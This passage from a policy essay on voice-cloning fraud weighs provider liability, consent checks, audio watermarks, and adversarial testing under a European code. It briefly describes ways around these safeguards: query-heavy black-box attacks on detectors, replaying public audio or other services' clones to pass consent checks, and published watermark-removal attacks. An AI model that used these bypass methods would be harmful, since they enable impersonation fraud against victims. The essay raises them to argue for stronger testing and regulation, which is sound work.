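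The code also creates a small opening for attackers. Signatories must give journalists, researchers and civil society groups free access to their detectors "without any restriction on the volume of requests". Black-box attacks like those in *AudioMarkBench* need thousands of queries, and someone who stole a researcher's login or posed as a researcher could make that many. Signatories can reduce the risk by verifying these users and watching for long runs of nearly identical files. They may also publish the detector as software, but an online service is the better choice because published software would give every attacker white-box access.

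### Who should bear the responsibility

Advocates of stricter duties argue that providers earn money from cloning, know that fraudsters use it and can add checks more cheaply than victims can protect themselves. *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), testimony to the Senate Committee on Aging, places voice generators in a "scam stack" with data brokers, caller-ID spoofers and payment services. Winters, who directs AI and privacy work at the Consumer Federation of America, grants that nothing will stop every scam, but he wants accountability throughout the stack because individual vigilance no longer protects people well enough.

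Profiting from voice cloning is a weak reason by itself to hold providers responsible for preventing its misuse. Phone companies and banks also profit from the calls and transfers, and profit shows who could pay for a safeguard more than who should have prevented the harm. Providers' control over their tools is a better reason, because a hosted service can refuse at several points before a victim's phone rings, while the bank sees only a customer sending money. But the bank can delay a payment whatever software made the voice, so a duty on providers shouldn't replace one on banks.

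Whether providers are the cheapest place to prevent the harm depends partly on how many clones fraudsters make. Suppose that a consent check costs $1 per clone, including the time of honest customers, and that each fraudulent clone would lead to a loss of $5,400, the amount that Del Mastro sent. If the check makes 40% of fraudsters give up while the rest switch to downloaded software, it saves on average

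0.40 × $5,400 = $2,160

for each fraudulent clone it meets. It then pays for itself if at least one clone in 2,160 is for fraud. If 95% of the fraudsters switch, the saving falls to $270 and the check pays only if at least one clone in 270 is for fraud. The cost and both percentages are guesses, and some people who give up cloning would run ordinary scams instead. Providers are the only ones who could estimate the true share of fraudulent clones, which is a good reason for Congress to press for the kind of figures that Senator Hassan requested.

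Providers can have a duty even though, as opponents of provider liability point out, the fraudster is the culprit. The FTC accepts in the Rytr order that a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception if the supplier had reason to know about it. Ferguson's comparison with pencils fits developers of open-weight models better than it fits hosted cloning services. A hosted service processes every word its customers submit, but a developer can't see what people do with a model once they have downloaded it, much as a pencil maker can't read what its customers write.

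The calculation shows that open-weight models reduce but don't eliminate the benefit of a duty on hosted services. Consent checks would burden honest customers who have lost their voice more than others, so these customers need a route through manual review. For most other honest customers, the burden is small. Speechify, for example, began as a reading aid for people with dyslexia, and someone who listens to a textbook in a ready-made voice would never see a consent check. Only customers who want to clone a voice would have to complete one, which would take them a minute.

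The case for basic checks therefore seems stronger than the case against them, even though determined attackers can beat the checks. It supports a duty on providers to make misuse harder, but it doesn't establish that they should pay for every loss.

### Reasonable steps, honest claims and liability for losses

A duty to take **reasonable steps** is judged by what a provider does, so a successful attack wouldn't by itself breach it. Given the tests of consent checks, a ticked box alone is hard to defend as reasonable for a service that clones any voice from a few seconds of audio. The provider could also ask the speaker to read a new phrase, check that the voice matches, test for spoofed audio and limit the number of attempts. What counts as reasonable should also change with the evidence. A company that learns that clones made elsewhere pass its check, and doesn't change the check for a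 year, has a weaker excuse than one that didn't know.

A duty **not to overstate** a safeguard is the easiest of these duties to justify, because it requires no new technology and applies equally to providers, detector vendors and developers of open-weight models. A company that advertises a detector as 99.9% accurate should have to state which recordings it tested the detector on and whether anyone tried to fool it. The FTC can already act on false claims, and in the Rytr order it promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. However, a provider can satisfy this duty by promising nothing, so the duty is not enough on its own.

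**Strict liability for the loss** would make a provider repay victims even if it had done everything reasonable to prevent the fraud. Providers would have a strong incentive to prevent fraud, and victims would not have to prove carelessness. But victims would still have to prove which company's tool made the clone, and nobody has publicly identified the tool used in Del Mastro's case. Strict liability could punish the providers that make their speech traceable, because a company whose watermark survives the phone line would be easy to identify and sue, while one that marks nothing and deletes its logs would usually escape.

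A legislature could avoid this by making providers liable for losses only when they skipped a required safeguard. If an investigator had good evidence that a clip came from a company that had failed to keep required logs, the company would have to show that the clip wasn't its own. Providers would then gain nothing by being untraceable, and one that ran proper checks wouldn't owe money when a skilled attacker got through.

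### Requiring tests by adaptive attackers

A rule that requires only a watermark or a consent check leaves providers free to install the weakest version of either. A provider that tested AudioSeal's watermark only against MP3 compression could truthfully report perfect detection, even though published attacks remove it.

The European code requires signatories to assess how well their marks resist deliberate copying, removal and regeneration, using the same error measures as in ordinary tests. They must also test what happens when audio is played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded, which defeated most of the watermarks that Wen and colleagues tried. These are the right things to test, but the code sets no minimum score for them, and signatories choose which attacks are plausible. Until recognised tests exist, they also use their own benchmarks, and they decide whether to bring in outside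 experts. A provider could therefore comply by testing against attacks that it expects its marks to withstand.

EU lawmakers have gone further for a different harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban systems that foreseeably generate realistic non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. The ban covers audio as well as pictures. According to an explanatory recital, adequate safeguards must demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce such output, even when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways "without significant technical modification".

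That phrase would suit consent checks for voice cloning quite well. Playing a public video into the microphone requires no technical modification, and neither does submitting a consent statement made with another cloning service. Any provider should foresee both attacks, so a rule could reasonably require that they rarely succeed. Retraining a speech generator to fool a particular detector takes far more skill, and a small company shouldn't be in breach of the law because an attacker did so.

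A minimum score makes less sense for resistance to deliberate watermark removal. Published attacks defeat every widely used scheme, so regulators would have to ban nearly all providers or choose a weak attack for the test. They could instead set a minimum score for surviving ordinary processing and require providers to measure and report how well their watermarks resist removal. Buyers, banks and courts would then know how much weight to give a missing watermark, and providers would have some reason to compete on resistance to removal.

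The tests needn't take long. If outside testers submit 300 cloned consent readings at two minutes each, the work takes ten hours. If none passes, the true success rate of that method is probably below 1%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval after *n* failures in a row is roughly 3/*n*. An attacker with unlimited attempts might still get through, and the result would apply only to the methods tested. Testers should vary the cloning system, learn from each rejection and retest after the provider fixes the flaws they found. They should also count how many genuine speakers the check rejects, because otherwise a provider could pass by refusing nearly everyone.

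Small companies could share the cost of testing watermarks. The European code already lets a provider rely on tests by the company that supplied its watermark, and one thorough attack on SynthID would inform every provider that uses it in the same way. Each provider would still have to test its own settings, because even a strong watermark can't help identify files that the software leaves unmarked.

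Publishing test results could help attackers, but mainly if the method is included. A public summary could give the attacker's level of access, the number of attempts and the share that succeeded while the voice remained recognisable, with the method disclosed only to the regulator. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked for public summaries of test results in its comments on a draft of the European code. Under the final version, regulators can request the documentation but providers don't have to publish it, so a bank deciding how far to trust a watermark may never see its test results.
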